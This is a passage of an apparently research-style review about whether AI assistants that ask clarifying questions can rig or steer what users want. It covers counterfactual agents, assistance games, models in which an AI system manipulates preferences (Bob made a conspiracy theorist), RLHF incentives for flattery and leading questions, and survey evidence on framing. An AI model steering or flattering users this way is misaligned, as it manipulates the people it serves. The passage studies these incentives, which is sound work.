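The counterfactual agent illustrates a remedy that can make any learning process uninfluenceable. Armstrong and colleagues explain it with the example of a reward written in an envelope. If an agent is told to maximise the reward that someone wrote an hour ago, it can't change what was written. If it is told to maximise whatever reward the envelope will contain in an hour, it can write the contents itself. The counterfactual agent instead maximises the reward that the envelope would have contained in an hour if nobody had switched the agent on. It can still write a message, but it learns nothing from doing so about what would have been there if it had stayed off.

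In symbols, the designer picks a default policy π and defines the goal in each environment by what the agent would have learned from following it:

$$P(R\mid\eta_\pi,\mu)=\sum_{h}P(h\mid\pi,\mu)\,P(R\mid h,\rho)$$

In the grid, the default policy is to walk straight to the mother, but the agent doesn't have to follow it. It can act at once if it already knows what she would say. Otherwise, it has a reason to go and ask her.

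For this to work, the designer must choose the default policy in advance and define "asking" and "parent" so that the agent can't satisfy the definitions in some unintended way. Armstrong and colleagues add that a learning process that people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable. This is awkward because designers usually want to be able to correct a system after they discover a mistake.

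The agent must also be able to work out the counterfactual. This is easy in the grid, where the mother gives the same answer whenever the agent reaches her. It is harder when the agent's presence has already changed the conversation. Ana's assistant, for example, can't observe how Ana would have answered a question it never asked.

The remedy also doesn't ensure that the default question is a good one. If the designer's default is "You'd rather have the higher salary, wouldn't you?", the assistant can't influence Ana's answer to it, so the process is uninfluenceable even though the designer has already steered her.

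*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes another way to make learning uninfluenceable, called direct learning. A direct learning agent tries to optimise the reward function that the user intended, and treats the user's answers as evidence of that function rather than as what creates it.

### The reply from assistance games

Assistance games turn this idea into a two-player model. In *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), a human and a robot act in a shared world and receive the same reward, R(s, a_H, a_R; θ). The reward depends on the state of the world s, the human's action a_H, the robot's action a_R, and θ, which encodes what the human wants. Only the human observes θ at the start. Because the robot's payoff is the human's actual reward, the robot has a reason to learn about θ without being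 told to, and the human has a reason to teach it.

In one of their examples, a human makes two items, each a paperclip or a staple, while a robot watches. The robot then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple 1 − θ. If θ is 0.49, the human's best choice considered alone is two staples, worth 1.02. A robot that sees this choice and assumes the human is maximizing the value of those two items learns only that θ is below one half. If it initially considered every value of θ equally likely, it makes 90 staples, worth 45.9. If the human instead makes one of each, worth 1, the robot infers that the two are about equally valuable and makes 50 of each, worth 50. The human's items are then worth 0.02 less, but the robot's are worth 4.1 more.

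The assistance game also removes the incentive to steer. When a robot asks question q and hears answer o, its beliefs about θ change, but on average they stay where they were:

$$\sum_{o}P(o\mid q)\,P(\theta\mid o,q)=P(\theta)$$

This holds for every question, because asking doesn't change θ. In Armstrong and colleagues' terms, the process is uninfluenceable, and θ is part of the environment. If Ana wants the museum job but a question that emphasizes salary gets her to say "the bank", an assistant in this game loses reward. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) likewise argue in *AssistanceZero* that assistance games remove incentives for deception because the assistant's performance depends on the true hidden reward, not the person's feedback.

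The reply depends on θ existing before the assistant asks about it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues define θ as static and observed only by the human, so every principal has a settled preference and knows what it is. That fits the flight booking. But if Ana has no preference until she decides, the assistant's score has no true θ to depend on, and the argument that steering her lowers that score fails.

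The robot also needs an accurate model of how people answer questions. Suppose an assistant thinks there is a 40% chance that a traveller wants the fastest flight and a 60% chance she wants the cheapest. It asks, "You'd like the fast one, wouldn't you?" Travellers who want the fast flight say yes 95% of the time, and those who want the cheap one say yes 60% of the time, out of politeness. After a yes, an assistant that knows this puts the chance of "fast" at 51%, and should probably ask again in a different way. An assistant that believes all answers are 90% accurate puts it at 86%. Averaged over both possible answers, this second assistant's confidence in "fast" rises from 40% to about 65%, purely because of the wording.

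An assistant with the mistaken model would not plan this, because it believes the question is neutral. But if a developer trained the assistant by trial and error and scored it by its own final beliefs, the training could favour leading questions whenever the fast flight was easier to book.

*The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (2019) relaxes the assumption that people know what they want. In the model, a person faces a bandit problem, which is a repeated choice among options with unknown payoffs, and learns by experience, like someone who has to taste durian to find out whether they like it. In simulations, a robot that correctly modelled how the person was learning could help people using any of the four imperfect learning strategies tested. A robot that assumed the person was already choosing nearly optimally could do worse than no robot. The model still assumes that the person's preferences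 are fixed, even though the person has to discover them.

Others have kept the assumption and made the games larger. Laidlaw and colleagues built an assistant for the block-building game Minecraft, in a setting with more than 10^400 possible goals. A simulated human working alone completed 70.8% of a house using 200 building actions. With the assistant, the pair completed 79.8%, and the simulated human used 158 actions. In a study with real players, the assistant also significantly reduced the number of actions they took, and they rated it nearly as helpful as an expert human. It also learned from corrections. When it built the walls too high and the player broke one block, it removed the other extra blocks.

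This is good evidence that assistance games can work on large problems. It is weaker evidence about unsettled preferences, because the design left out the difficult part of Ana's choice. Each goal was a specific arrangement of blocks that the human could see and the assistant could not.

Newer work keeps this assumption. In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026), the human still knows the objective, and both players know the prior over possible objectives. In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) let preferences differ between rounds, but the whole sequence must be fixed before play begins. Under that condition, they give efficient algorithms that in the long run earn at least 1 − 1/e (about 63%) of what the best fixed pair of strategies could have earned in hindsight. They also prove that no efficient algorithm can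 guarantee a better fraction, given a standard assumption in complexity theory.

They then drop the condition and let an adversary choose each preference after seeing the earlier rounds. With three possible preferences and a human who can send only two signals, some fixed code would, in hindsight, have conveyed the right preference in at least two thirds of the rounds. The adversary can limit the learners to half, so they do worse than that code by at least a sixth of the rounds, however long they play. This isn't a model of steering, because the adversary picks the preferences and the assistant has no part in changing them. But it shows that the guarantee depends on preferences not responding to what the learners do.

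### When actions change preferences

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, make preferences part of what an AI system's actions can change. A Markov decision process is a standard model of choice over time, in which each action leads to a new state of the world and earns a reward. Carroll and colleagues define a dynamic-reward version, in which the transition probabilities are

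$$\mathcal{T}(s_{t+1},\theta_{t+1}\mid s_t,\theta_t,a_t)$$

so that the action a_t affects both the next state of the world, s, and the person's next "cognitive state", θ. A cognitive state includes anything that affects the person's evaluations, such as beliefs and moods as well as preferences, and each one has its own reward function.

In their example, an AI system can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob starts in his natural state, in which he rates being shown them at −100. Once he has become a conspiracy theorist, he rates them at +100. If the system then does nothing, he returns to his natural state. Suppose doing nothing counts as 0 and the system maximises the total of Bob's ratings at the time of each action. Over two steps, influencing him totals −100 + 100 = 0, the same as doing nothing. Over three steps, it totals 100, so the system turns Bob into a conspiracy theorist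 and keeps him that way.

The present Bob never wants the system to influence him, and the converted Bob always does, so no policy is best for both. Carroll and colleagues call this normative ambiguity. An assistance game avoids it by having only one θ. Here the designer has to choose which Bob's ratings count. This is a formal version of the dispute over whether to consult a person before or after a transformative experience. Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways to make the choice.

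| Objective | Whose ratings count | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's at each moment | Can pay the system to change the person |
| Final reward | The person's at the end | Ignores every objection made along the way |
| Initial reward | The person's at the start | Can lock those preferences in |
| Natural shifts reward | Those the person would have had without the system | Rules out improving on that path, and can still reward influence |
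| Constrained real-time reward | The person's at each moment, with no influence allowed | May leave little for the system to do |
| Myopic reward | The person's now, looking one step ahead | Can still reward influence that pays at once, such as clickbait |
| Privileged reward | One set that the designer considers correct | Someone has to choose it |
| ParetoUD | All those the person could come to have | May allow only inaction |

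Initial reward is a natural remedy for rigging, because nothing the system does can alter what the person wanted at the start. But an uninfluenceable process like this protects only the goal that the agent learns. The system can still change the person, and pursuing the goal can make them miserable. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from Derek Parfit, in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, although he would dislike the life once he had it. A system that serves his initial preferences pushes him into poetry and keeps him there, even though he rates each step at −10.

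Their own proposal, ParetoUD, is the most cautious. It first requires a policy to be unambiguously desirable, meaning that every reward function the person could come to have rates it at least as highly as inaction:

$$EU_\theta(\pi)\ \geq\ EU_\theta(\pi_{\text{noop}})\quad\text{for all }\theta\in\Theta$$

EU_θ is the expected total reward by the standards of θ, Θ is the set of cognitive states the person could reach, and π_noop is the policy of always doing nothing. Among the policies that pass, the system picks one that can't be made better under one reward function without becoming worse under another.

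Influence can pass this test if every version of the person would welcome it. But any version can veto it, so when they disagree strongly, inaction may be the only policy left. For example, Bob's present self vetoes showing him any conspiracy theories, and the system has no other action available.

A clarifying question can fail the same test if it changes what someone wants. Ana found it reasonable to weigh interest anywhere from 2, which favors the bank job, to 5, which favors the museum job. If she would have taken the bank job but the assistant's question leads her to the museum, she loses 4 points at a weight of 2. If the question instead leads her from the museum to the bank, she loses 5 points at a weight of 5. Any question that changes her choice therefore fails the test. The assistant could still negotiate the extra €6,000, because that puts the bank ahead at every weight.

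Carroll and colleagues accept that the criterion is often too strict. If no action is unambiguously good, they write, designers may need to reconsider whether to build the system at all. They point out that people help one another acceptably without a theory of which self should count, and hope that AI systems can do the same. Their formalism can't settle the matter by itself, because the same numbers could describe a case in which Bob would later be right to value the influence on him, and that case could deserve a quite different verdict.

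The definition of influence also needs a baseline. Carroll and colleagues use what would have happened if the system had done nothing, which is hard to define for an assistant that someone consults every day. They also assume that the designer knows all of the person's possible reward functions and how actions change them. They argue that this strengthens their conclusion, since the conflict between selves remains even with perfect knowledge. Kanwal and Tran, who build on this work, conclude that influence on preferences is unavoidable and not always bad, so developers should govern it instead of trying to eliminate it.

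### How far present systems resemble the models

The child in the grid uses an explicit rule to revise its reward function as it goes along, and it knows the relevant probabilities. Developers usually build language models differently. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people judge which of a model's outputs are better, a second model learns to predict those judgements, and developers train the first to produce outputs that the second scores highly. A user's answer to a clarifying question changes what the language model does next but not the reward it was trained on, so the theorem about riggable processes doesn't apply directly to such a conversation.

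Assistance games also differ from common practice. *Post-mortem-ing my earliest ML research paper, 7 years later*, a retrospective by the bandit paper's first author, says that these formalisms never gained much traction and were too hard to apply to large models. The form of RLHF that became the default is much cruder, with no human acting alongside the AI and no explicit account of people's uncertainty about their own preferences. A developer therefore can't claim that the safety argument for assistance games applies to an ordinary chatbot.

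Carroll and colleagues think RLHF more closely resembles their final-reward objective, because people compare outputs after reading them. An output can therefore be rated higher by winning the reader over. They note that this would lead one to expect flattery from language models, but the match relies on simplifications, and flattery could have other causes. The evidence that the incentive exists is stronger than the evidence for how much flattery it causes.

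RLHF may also produce too few questions. Laidlaw and colleagues argue that training a model to give highly rated single replies discourages it from asking for clarification, since a question postpones the useful answer. Such a model has little opportunity to plan a series of leading questions. It has more if developers train it on whole tasks, where the user answers questions along the way and the final score depends on the user's satisfaction. Carroll and colleagues find that longer horizons make more kinds of influence possible, although they can also expose the long-term drawbacks of tricks like clickbait.

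Even then, training might not find the policy that is best in the models. Laidlaw and colleagues tried a widely used reinforcement learning method on their Minecraft game, and the assistant learned to build almost nothing, because most of its early guesses were wrong and it lost points for them. A formal result about the best policy is a reason to look for steering in trained systems, but we can't use it to predict how often steering will occur.

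The models also assume that a question can influence the answer. Whether it does, and by how much, depends on the people being asked. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) reports some success in shifting participants' stated preferences towards a chosen model by rewording the question.

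## Surveys and laboratory studies of how questions shape answers

Most of the evidence that a question can change its answer comes from studies in which human survey interviewers or experimenters asked the questions. Much of it is older than AI alignment and concerns political opinions, gambles and coffee mugs. But the interviewers, like Ana's assistant, were trying to find out what someone wanted or thought by asking.

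### Answers from people without opinions

The political scientist Philip Converse analysed interviews that a University of Michigan team held with the same American voters in 1956, 1958 and 1960. One question was whether the government should leave electric power and housing to private business. On a typical issue, only about 13 people in 20 took the same side in two successive interviews, compared with the 10 in 20 expected if everyone had answered by flipping a coin.

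Suppose a share s of voters have a fixed opinion and the rest flip a coin each time they are asked. The share who take the same side twice is then s + (1 − s)/2. If 65% take the same side twice, only 30% have a fixed opinion.

*Nonattitudes* (Smith, 1981) reviews why Converse rejected the explanation that voters had changed their minds. Overall opinion hardly moved, so switches in one direction would have had to cancel out switches in the other almost exactly. Answers given four years apart also matched about as well as answers given two years apart, whereas gradual changes of mind should have weakened the match. On power and housing, the coin-flip model fitted almost perfectly, and Converse estimated that fewer than one voter in five had a real opinion. The others were giving non-attitudes, answers that people with no view supply to be helpful or to avoid looking ignorant.

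Christopher Achen and Robert Erikson each reanalysed the interviews and concluded instead that most voters had stable opinions that vague questions measured badly. Converse's partial answer was that voters who had brought up an issue unprompted gave much steadier answers to the standard question about it, so the question worked for people who cared. Smith concludes that there is probably a continuum from firm opinions through weak ones to none. When an assistant's user keeps changing her answer, a clearer question will help if the wording was at fault, but not if she never had a view.

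Some surveys asked about things on which nobody could be expected to have a view. George Bishop and colleagues (1980) asked people in the Cincinnati area about a "Public Affairs Act" that did not exist, and a third took sides. When interviewers began by offering the option of having no opinion, only about one in ten did. Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser asked a national sample about two real but very obscure bills, and between 26% and 31% gave opinions.

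Not all of these answers were random. Many people who supported the Monetary Control Act had apparently inferred from its name that it would curb inflation, though it dealt with bank regulation. *Fictitious issues revisited* also concludes that people work out what the question probably means and answer that. People were more likely to offer an opinion on a fictitious issue if they said they were interested in politics, and less likely if they knew more about politics.

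The same thing happens with important laws. *Measuring Opinions vs. Non-Opinions* reports experiments on the USA Patriot Act, the security law that Congress passed after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Reported opinion varied greatly with the wording, because people who knew little about the law looked for clues in the question. Similarly, a traveller asked "Would you like flexible-fare protection?" might guess from the name what it covers and say yes, and the assistant might then buy something different from what she expected.

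Offering "don't know" as an answer helps, but people use it to mean different things. In a national survey on wind energy that Smith describes, 45% of the "don't know" answers came from people who were torn between the alternatives. An assistant could offer "I haven't thought about it" and "I can't choose" as separate answers. Information is more likely to help someone who hasn't thought about the question, because someone who can't choose may have incomplete preferences.

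### What people say they would pay

Governments sometimes need to know how much people value things that nobody sells, such as wild birds. In a contingent-valuation survey, economists describe a programme that would protect one of these things and ask people how much they would pay for the programme.

William Desvousges and colleagues (1993) asked people what they would pay for nets to keep migrating birds from dying in ponds of waste oil. They told separate groups that the nets would save 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 birds a year. The average offers were $80, $78 and $88. Because a hundredfold increase in the number of birds raised the average offer by only a tenth, it is hard to see these answers as reports of what the birds were worth to respondents, even if people value each additional bird less. Daniel Kahneman and Jack Knetsch had suggested that people who answer such questions are buying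 moral satisfaction. On that view, the respondents did care about birds but had no dollar value per bird in mind.

Large sums depended on whether courts would trust these surveys. After the tanker *Exxon Valdez* spilled oil off Alaska in 1989, researchers working for the state used a contingent-valuation survey to put the harm at $2.8 billion. Exxon funded research by critics of the method, including the bird study. The method's defenders pointed out that respondents had also read what share of the bird population was at stake. The shares ran from "much less than 1%" to "about 2%", so all three losses may have seemed small.

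In 1993 a US government panel led by the economists Kenneth Arrow and Robert Solow concluded that such surveys could give courts a starting point if they met strict conditions. Interviewers had to ask people to vote for or against a programme at a stated cost, remind them of their budgets and of other things they could buy, and check that the answers varied with how much the programme protected. Richard Carson (1997) later listed more than thirty comparisons in which people did offer significantly more for more protection. Critics replied that an increase can be statistically significant and still far too small.

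The dispute never fully ended, but neither side would defend asking a quick question and multiplying the answer. Suppose a traveller tells her assistant that she would pay €20 extra for a flight that emits 100 kg less carbon dioxide. The assistant shouldn't infer that she would pay €200 to avoid a tonne. She may have meant that she would like to do something for the climate and that €20 seemed a decent amount.

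### Lives saved and lives lost

Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman (1981) gave the best-known demonstration of a framing effect. They asked students to imagine that the United States was preparing for a disease expected to kill 600 people. One group chose between a programme that would save 200 people and one with a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Of the 152 students in this group, 72% chose the certain option.

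The other group read about the same programmes in terms of deaths. With the certain option, 400 people would die. With the gamble, there was a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would. Of the 155 students in this group, 22% chose the certain option, compared with 72% in the first group. Each student saw only one version, so none gave contradictory answers. But if the groups were alike, the wording determined the choice of at least half the students.

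The effect has held up, although it is probably smaller than the original study found. Many Labs (2014), a replication project, gave the same problem to more than 6,000 people in 36 samples. The average effect was about half as large as in the original but still substantial.

Researchers dispute whether the two versions are equivalent. David Mandel (2014) found that many people read "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200", which makes the certain option better than it is in the version about deaths. When he wrote "exactly 200", the effect disappeared. Chick, Reyna and Corbin (2016) then found framing effects even among people whom they had instructed to read the numbers as exact. Mandel's objection therefore seems to explain some of the results but not all. It also suggests that two wordings of a clarifying question that are equivalent to the writer may mean different things to the reader.

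An assistant can easily produce the same pattern by accident. "Nine in ten travellers make this connection" and "One in ten travellers misses this connection" describe the same risk, but a traveller may accept the connection after reading one and refuse it after reading the other.

### Choosing one bet and pricing the other higher

The format of a question can matter as much as its wording. Consider two bets:

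- an 8/9 chance of winning $4
- a 1/9 chance of winning $40.

In an experiment by Tversky, Paul Slovic and Kahneman (1990), 71% of participants chose a likely win over a long shot when they had to pick one bet. When they had to name a price for each, 67% gave the long shot the higher price. So at least 38% chose the likely win but put a higher price on the long shot, which is called a preference reversal.

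Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971) discovered that people may choose one bet over another but bid more for the one they rejected. In their first experiment, 127 of 173 students bid more for the long shot every time they had earlier chosen the likelier win from a pair. Lichtenstein and Slovic then repeated the experiment in a Las Vegas casino, where gamblers playing with their own money did much the same.

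The economists David Grether and Charles Plott (1979) suspected that the psychologists had made a mistake, perhaps by giving people too little reason to think, so they ran their own version designed to remove such flaws. When participants chose the bet more likely to win, they reversed their preference 56% of the time with nothing at stake and 70% of the time with real money at stake.

Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman traced about two thirds of the reversals to people overpricing the long shot. Naming a price in dollars seems to draw attention to the $40 prize and away from the small chance of winning it. Only about a tenth of the reversals came from circular preferences, where someone ranks A above B, B above C and C above A. These results are fairly encouraging for the idea that people have preferences to report, since most of these participants may have had a consistent ranking that their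 prices didn't reflect. If so, it would be better to ask them to choose rather than name a price.

The researchers worked this out by adding questions designed to separate the explanations. Someone who had only the prices would have seen nothing wrong. An assistant that asks "What is the most you'd pay for each flight?" could therefore book a different flight for the same traveller than one that asks "Which flight would you take?", and each would have a record of her answer to justify the booking.

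### The order of thoughts

Query theory is a possible explanation for such shifts. Eric Johnson, Gerald Häubl and Anat Keinan (2007) proposed that people work out what something is worth by asking themselves a series of questions. Thinking of answers to one question makes it harder to think of answers to the next, so earlier questions have more influence.

People who own a coffee mug typically demand about twice as much to give it up as others would forgo to get one. Researchers tested whether the order of people's thoughts could explain this gap by having participants write down their thoughts while they settled on a price. Owners tended to begin with reasons for having the mug, and non-owners with reasons for having the money. When the researchers prompted the thoughts in the opposite order, the gap disappeared. Changing the order alone also produced a similar gap among people who did not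 own a mug.

Hardisty, Johnson and Weber (2010) applied the theory to choices such as one between two otherwise identical flights, one of which cost about $8 more because it included a charge for carbon emissions. Some participants saw the charge called a "tax" and others saw it called an "offset". Among 898 Americans, the label changed the choices of Republicans and independents but not those of Democrats. The word "tax" apparently led some people to think first of reasons against the more expensive ticket. The difference between the parties also fits the idea that a label has less effect on people who already have a firm view about what it describes.

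If Ana's assistant asks what she would enjoy about the museum before it asks about the bank, query theory predicts that she will lean towards the museum. No order is neutral, because the assistant has to mention one job first. Choosing the order at random would remove any consistent bias across many users, but Ana would still hear only one order, and that order might decide her answer.

### Two paths and several questions

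*Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* directly tests the effect of question wording on the kind of comparison that developers use to train AI. Participants watched a vehicle take two short paths across a grid and said which they preferred. A learning algorithm then estimated what they valued from their answers. This required a preference model, an assumption about how people turn what they value into a choice between paths.

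In the paper's example, the vehicle loses 1 point for every move, gains 1 for each coin and gains 50 for reaching its destination. Suppose it starts five moves from the destination. On the left-hand path, it makes three moves away from the destination and collects two coins, for a total of −3 + 2 = −1. On the right-hand path, it makes three moves towards the destination and collects no coins, for a total of −3.

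The most common preference model uses partial return, which is the total reward along the path shown. The left-hand path wins, by −1 to −3. Another model uses regret, which measures how far the vehicle fell short of the best it could have done:

$$\text{regret}(\sigma)=V^*(\text{start})-\big[\text{return}(\sigma)+V^*(\text{end})\big]$$

Here σ is a path and V* is the most the vehicle can still earn from a given position. The best possible total from the start is 50 − 5 = 45. The left-hand path ends eight moves away, so its regret is 45 − (−1 + 42) = 4. The right-hand path ends two moves away, so its regret is 45 − (−3 + 48) = 0, and it is the better path.

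Both models allow for some randomness by using a logistic function to turn the difference between the paths into a probability. The partial return model predicts that people will choose the left-hand path 88% of the time, and the regret model predicts 2%. An algorithm that assumes the wrong model will therefore infer people's values incorrectly, even if everyone answers carefully.

The researchers knew what each model predicted for every pair of paths because they had taught participants the rewards beforehand. They compared a neutral question, "Which path do you prefer?", with questions meant to bring the answers closer to a particular model. In one experiment, every move on the map had a predictable result. A follow-up added tunnels that sent the vehicle to a random place, and a third model, change in expected return, which depends on where the vehicle actually comes out. Regret depends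 on the odds when the vehicle enters the tunnel, just as buying a lottery ticket can be a bad decision even if the ticket wins.

| Question | Intended model | Map | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" | Partial return | Predictable | Small shift towards the model, significant (p < 0.05) |
| "Which path reflects better decision-making?" | Regret | Predictable | Slight shift towards the model, not significant |
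| "Which path reflects better decision-making?" | Regret | With tunnels | No significant shift |
| "Which path do you prefer to start with?" | Change in expected return | With tunnels | Shift towards the model not significant, but a significant shift towards regret |

The question behind the last result was written to draw attention to where the vehicle ended up, but it significantly moved people towards a model the researchers hadn't intended. They had thought carefully about the wording and still couldn't reliably predict its effect.

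The experiments were small, with nine participants for each question on the predictable map and ten on the tunnel map. For the predictable map, the researchers discarded data from 33 of 60 people, mostly for failing tests of attention or understanding. Each remaining participant judged about 50 pairs, so the statistical tests used many judgements from few people. Where the study found no effect, there might still be a small one that it couldn't detect.

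Stronger interventions worked better. When the researchers showed people each path's partial return or regret, or trained them to calculate it, their answers moved significantly towards the intended model (p < 0.01 in each case). Training people on one game and testing them on another produced a significant shift only for partial return, probably because calculating regret tired people.

The result differs from a framing effect because "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" and "Which path reflects better decision-making?" are different questions, and a sensible person can answer "left" to one and "right" to the other. The researchers also assigned the participants' goal and kept it the same throughout. The experiment therefore shows that a system can misunderstand honest answers if it is wrong about which question people thought they were answering. It doesn't show that wording changes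 what people want.

The researchers regard this as an opportunity. In the predictable map, answers to the reworded questions more often led the algorithm to learn rewards that produced near-optimal driving, provided it assumed the matching model. A developer could use the same technique to make answers easier to learn from, or to get the answers it wants.

### Raters as survey respondents

People who rate AI outputs are in a similar position to survey respondents, so the wording of questions may affect their answers too. D'Alonzo, Kreuter and Booth (2026) argue in *Helpful, Harmless, Honest?* that RLHF is a hybrid of survey research and content moderation, because developers collect, filter and combine people's judgements, and the result determines what a model may say.

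Survey researchers are supposed to define the population they want to learn about and check that a question measures the intended concept. D'Alonzo and colleagues compare RLHF with surveys and find that current practice falls short on both, as well as in how developers combine and interpret the answers. Developers also tell raters in advance what counts as good behaviour, so a rating partly reflects the instructions. The paper relies on a critical reading of OpenAI's public documents since 2017, so it can't rule out better practices that the company hasn't disclosed. Outsiders have little else to go on, however. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes the collection of preference data as one of the most opaque parts of the process.

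Experiments on labelling suggest that question design can affect AI training data as well as survey answers. *Bringing Survey Methodology to Machine Learning*, by Eckman, Kern and colleagues, describes a study in which about 900 people labelled 3,000 tweets for hate speech and offensive language. The task had five versions, which differed in details such as whether both questions appeared on one screen. The researchers found that the version affected how many tweets people labelled as hateful or offensive, and how well models trained on the labels performed.

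In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) looked for non-attitudes in existing data. In PRISM, a collection of people's ratings of chatbot replies, they found 44 cases where the same person's scores for an identical exchange differed by at least 15 points on a scale of about 100. One person rated a chatbot's reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. The researchers judged 25 of the 44 to be non-attitudes and 14 to be constructed preferences. For example, someone rated a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 on one occasion and 54 on another, perhaps because it looked balanced one time and evasive the next.

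These cases show that people do this, but not how often, because the researchers selected them for being inconsistent. PluriHarms, in which 100 people rated how harmful various requests were, is a better guide. Three pairs of requests meant the same thing in different words. A person's two scores for a pair were within 15 points of each other 71% of the time and more than 30 points apart 17% of the time. One person gave a request for help in disabling a reactor's safety systems the maximum score of 100, and gave a reworded version 0.

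So most ratings held up when the wording changed, which matters in judging how serious the problem is. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that the remaining inconsistency doesn't average out. The less consistent half of the raters gave harm scores about 13 points lower than the more consistent half, and removing highly inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of the requests. The link between consistency and higher harm scores could be partly mechanical, because someone who scores nearly everything close to 100 will look both strict and consistent, whether or not they have thought about it. The researchers leave open whether removing inconsistent raters would produce a better model.

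Ana's answers to her own assistant should be steadier than the ratings of someone paid to score dozens of chatbot greetings, because she has to live with the job she chooses and the rater has little reason to care. But the wording of a question can still change her answers. The gamblers in Las Vegas reversed their preferences even though they cared about the money, which was their own.

### Practice and discussion

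Plott, who had failed to get rid of preference reversals, later defended the idea that people have underlying preferences they can discover. According to his discovered preference hypothesis (1996), people respond impulsively in an unfamiliar situation. With practice, feedback and a reason to care, they work out what they want, and their choices become consistent. On this view, most laboratory studies observe people before they reach that stage.

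Market studies provide some support. Cox and Grether (1996) had people price bets in repeated auctions. Reversals were common at first, but after five rounds in one type of auction, people's bids largely agreed with their choices. List (2003) gave people at a sports-card show one of two collectibles of similar value and offered to swap it for the other. If ownership made no difference, about half should have swapped. Only about 23% of ordinary visitors did, compared with about 45% of professional dealers, who trade regularly.

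People's answers can become stable without reflecting a preference they already had. Dan Ariely, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec (2003) asked some people whether they would listen to an unpleasant noise for 10 cents, and others whether they would do it for 50 cents. They then asked everyone how much money they would need to listen to it. Those who had been asked about 50 cents demanded about 60 cents on average, compared with about 40 cents for those asked about 10. Within each group, people sensibly demanded more for longer noises. In a related experiment, participants bid against each other over several rounds, and their bids converged on a price that still depended on the arbitrary starting number. Ariely and colleagues call this pattern coherent arbitrariness. An assistant that checked a person's answers only for consistency would have missed the influence of the starting number.

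People also can't practice many of the decisions where a clarifying question would be most valuable. Someone who orders groceries every week soon learns whether she likes the cheaper coffee, and her assistant can rely more on what she says about it. But Ana can't take both jobs several times to see which answer she settles on.

Deliberation may help with decisions that people make only once. In a deliberative poll, a method that the political scientist James Fishkin developed, researchers survey a random sample of people, then bring them together for a weekend or so. The participants read balanced briefing materials, discuss the issue in small groups, question experts and answer the survey again. Electricity companies in Texas held eight of these polls between 1996 and 1998. The share of customers willing to pay more each month for renewable energy rose from 52% to 84%.

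A change this large suggests that the original answers were a poor guide to what customers would want after learning more. It doesn't show that the new answers would last, or that different briefing materials would have produced the same ones. Christian List and colleagues (2013) came closer to finding evidence of better-formed opinions. After deliberation, participants' rankings fitted more closely onto a shared scale, such as from least to most regulation. The improvement was greatest on issues that had received little public attention, which people had presumably thought about least beforehand.

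An assistant that informs Ana before she decides offers a modest version of a deliberative poll. But choosing the facts also gives it influence over her, whereas in such a poll people from opposing sides usually check the briefing.

### Asking in several wordings

A remedy that takes less work is to ask the same question in different ways and compare the answers. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend this as a test for rating data, reasoning that a genuine preference should stay the same when a question is reworded without changing its meaning. Developers could repeat a small share of the questions in other words and use the results to judge how far to trust the rest of the answers.

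Suppose that 42% of travellers have a settled preference for a cheap flight, 28% have one for a fast flight, and the other 30% choose whichever the question's wording favours. If the assistant's question favours the fast flight, 58% of travellers will say "fast", but only 28% will have a settled preference for it. A traveller who says "fast" therefore has only a 48% chance of wanting the fast flight.

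Now the assistant asks again in words that favour the cheap flight. Those who want the fast flight say "fast" again, and the 30% switch to "cheap". In this idealised case, two questions separate the groups perfectly. Only the 58% who first said "fast" need the second question, because travellers who said "cheap" when the wording favoured "fast" have already shown that they want the cheap flight.

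In practice, a traveller who notices that she has heard the question before may repeat her answer to seem consistent, so the first wording influences both answers. Waiting longer before asking again makes this less likely but delays the booking. The assistant could also give different wordings to different users. That would show how much the wording matters on average, as it did in the disease problem, but not which users it affected.

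Consistent answers across different wordings can also mislead. As Ghafouri and colleagues point out, someone who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" will answer consistently, and a developer who meant "emotionally supportive" will consistently misunderstand them. Rewording the rest of the question won't reveal the misunderstanding, so the developer has to ask people what they took the word to mean.

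When the answers disagree, the assistant should not treat either one as a settled preference. Its next step depends on why they disagree. If the traveller overlooked the word "nonrefundable" in one version, she can correct her answer, but the answers may both be right if the versions asked different things. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* suggests collecting answers to several different questions, because the answers together contain more information than any one alone.

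The hardest case is a traveller who understood both versions, meant both answers and responded only to the wording. One proposal is to treat her as having a weak preference, so that if she picks the fast flight in 75% of wordings, the assistant records a 75% preference for it. Ghafouri and colleagues accept this where each wording brings out a legitimate consideration, but not where people are responding to surface features or have no preference. Even in the legitimate cases, the percentage depends on the choice of wordings. If three out of four mention the hours saved and one mentions the money, someone who follows the wording will be recorded as having a 75% preference for the fast flight, and reversing the mix would reduce that to 25%.

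The assistant could instead show the traveller both of her answers and ask her to resolve the conflict. Lichtenstein and Slovic tried this in interviews with some of the people who had reversed their preferences between bets. Some changed an answer once they saw the conflict, but a few stood by both even after the interviewer explained how they could lose money by acting on them. If the traveller changes an answer, the assistant has a decision to act on, but it still has to choose which answer to mention first when it asks.

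## Experiments in which a language model questions people

A language model can base each question on the person's last answer, whereas survey researchers write their questions in advance and ask everybody the same ones. Adapting the questions could help the model find out more about what someone wants, but it could also influence that person in ways nobody planned.

An early experiment in *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (Li, Tamkin and colleagues, 2025) gives good evidence for asking questions. GPT-4 questioned people for five minutes and then predicted their judgements, using a method called generative active task elicitation (GATE).

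### Five minutes of questions

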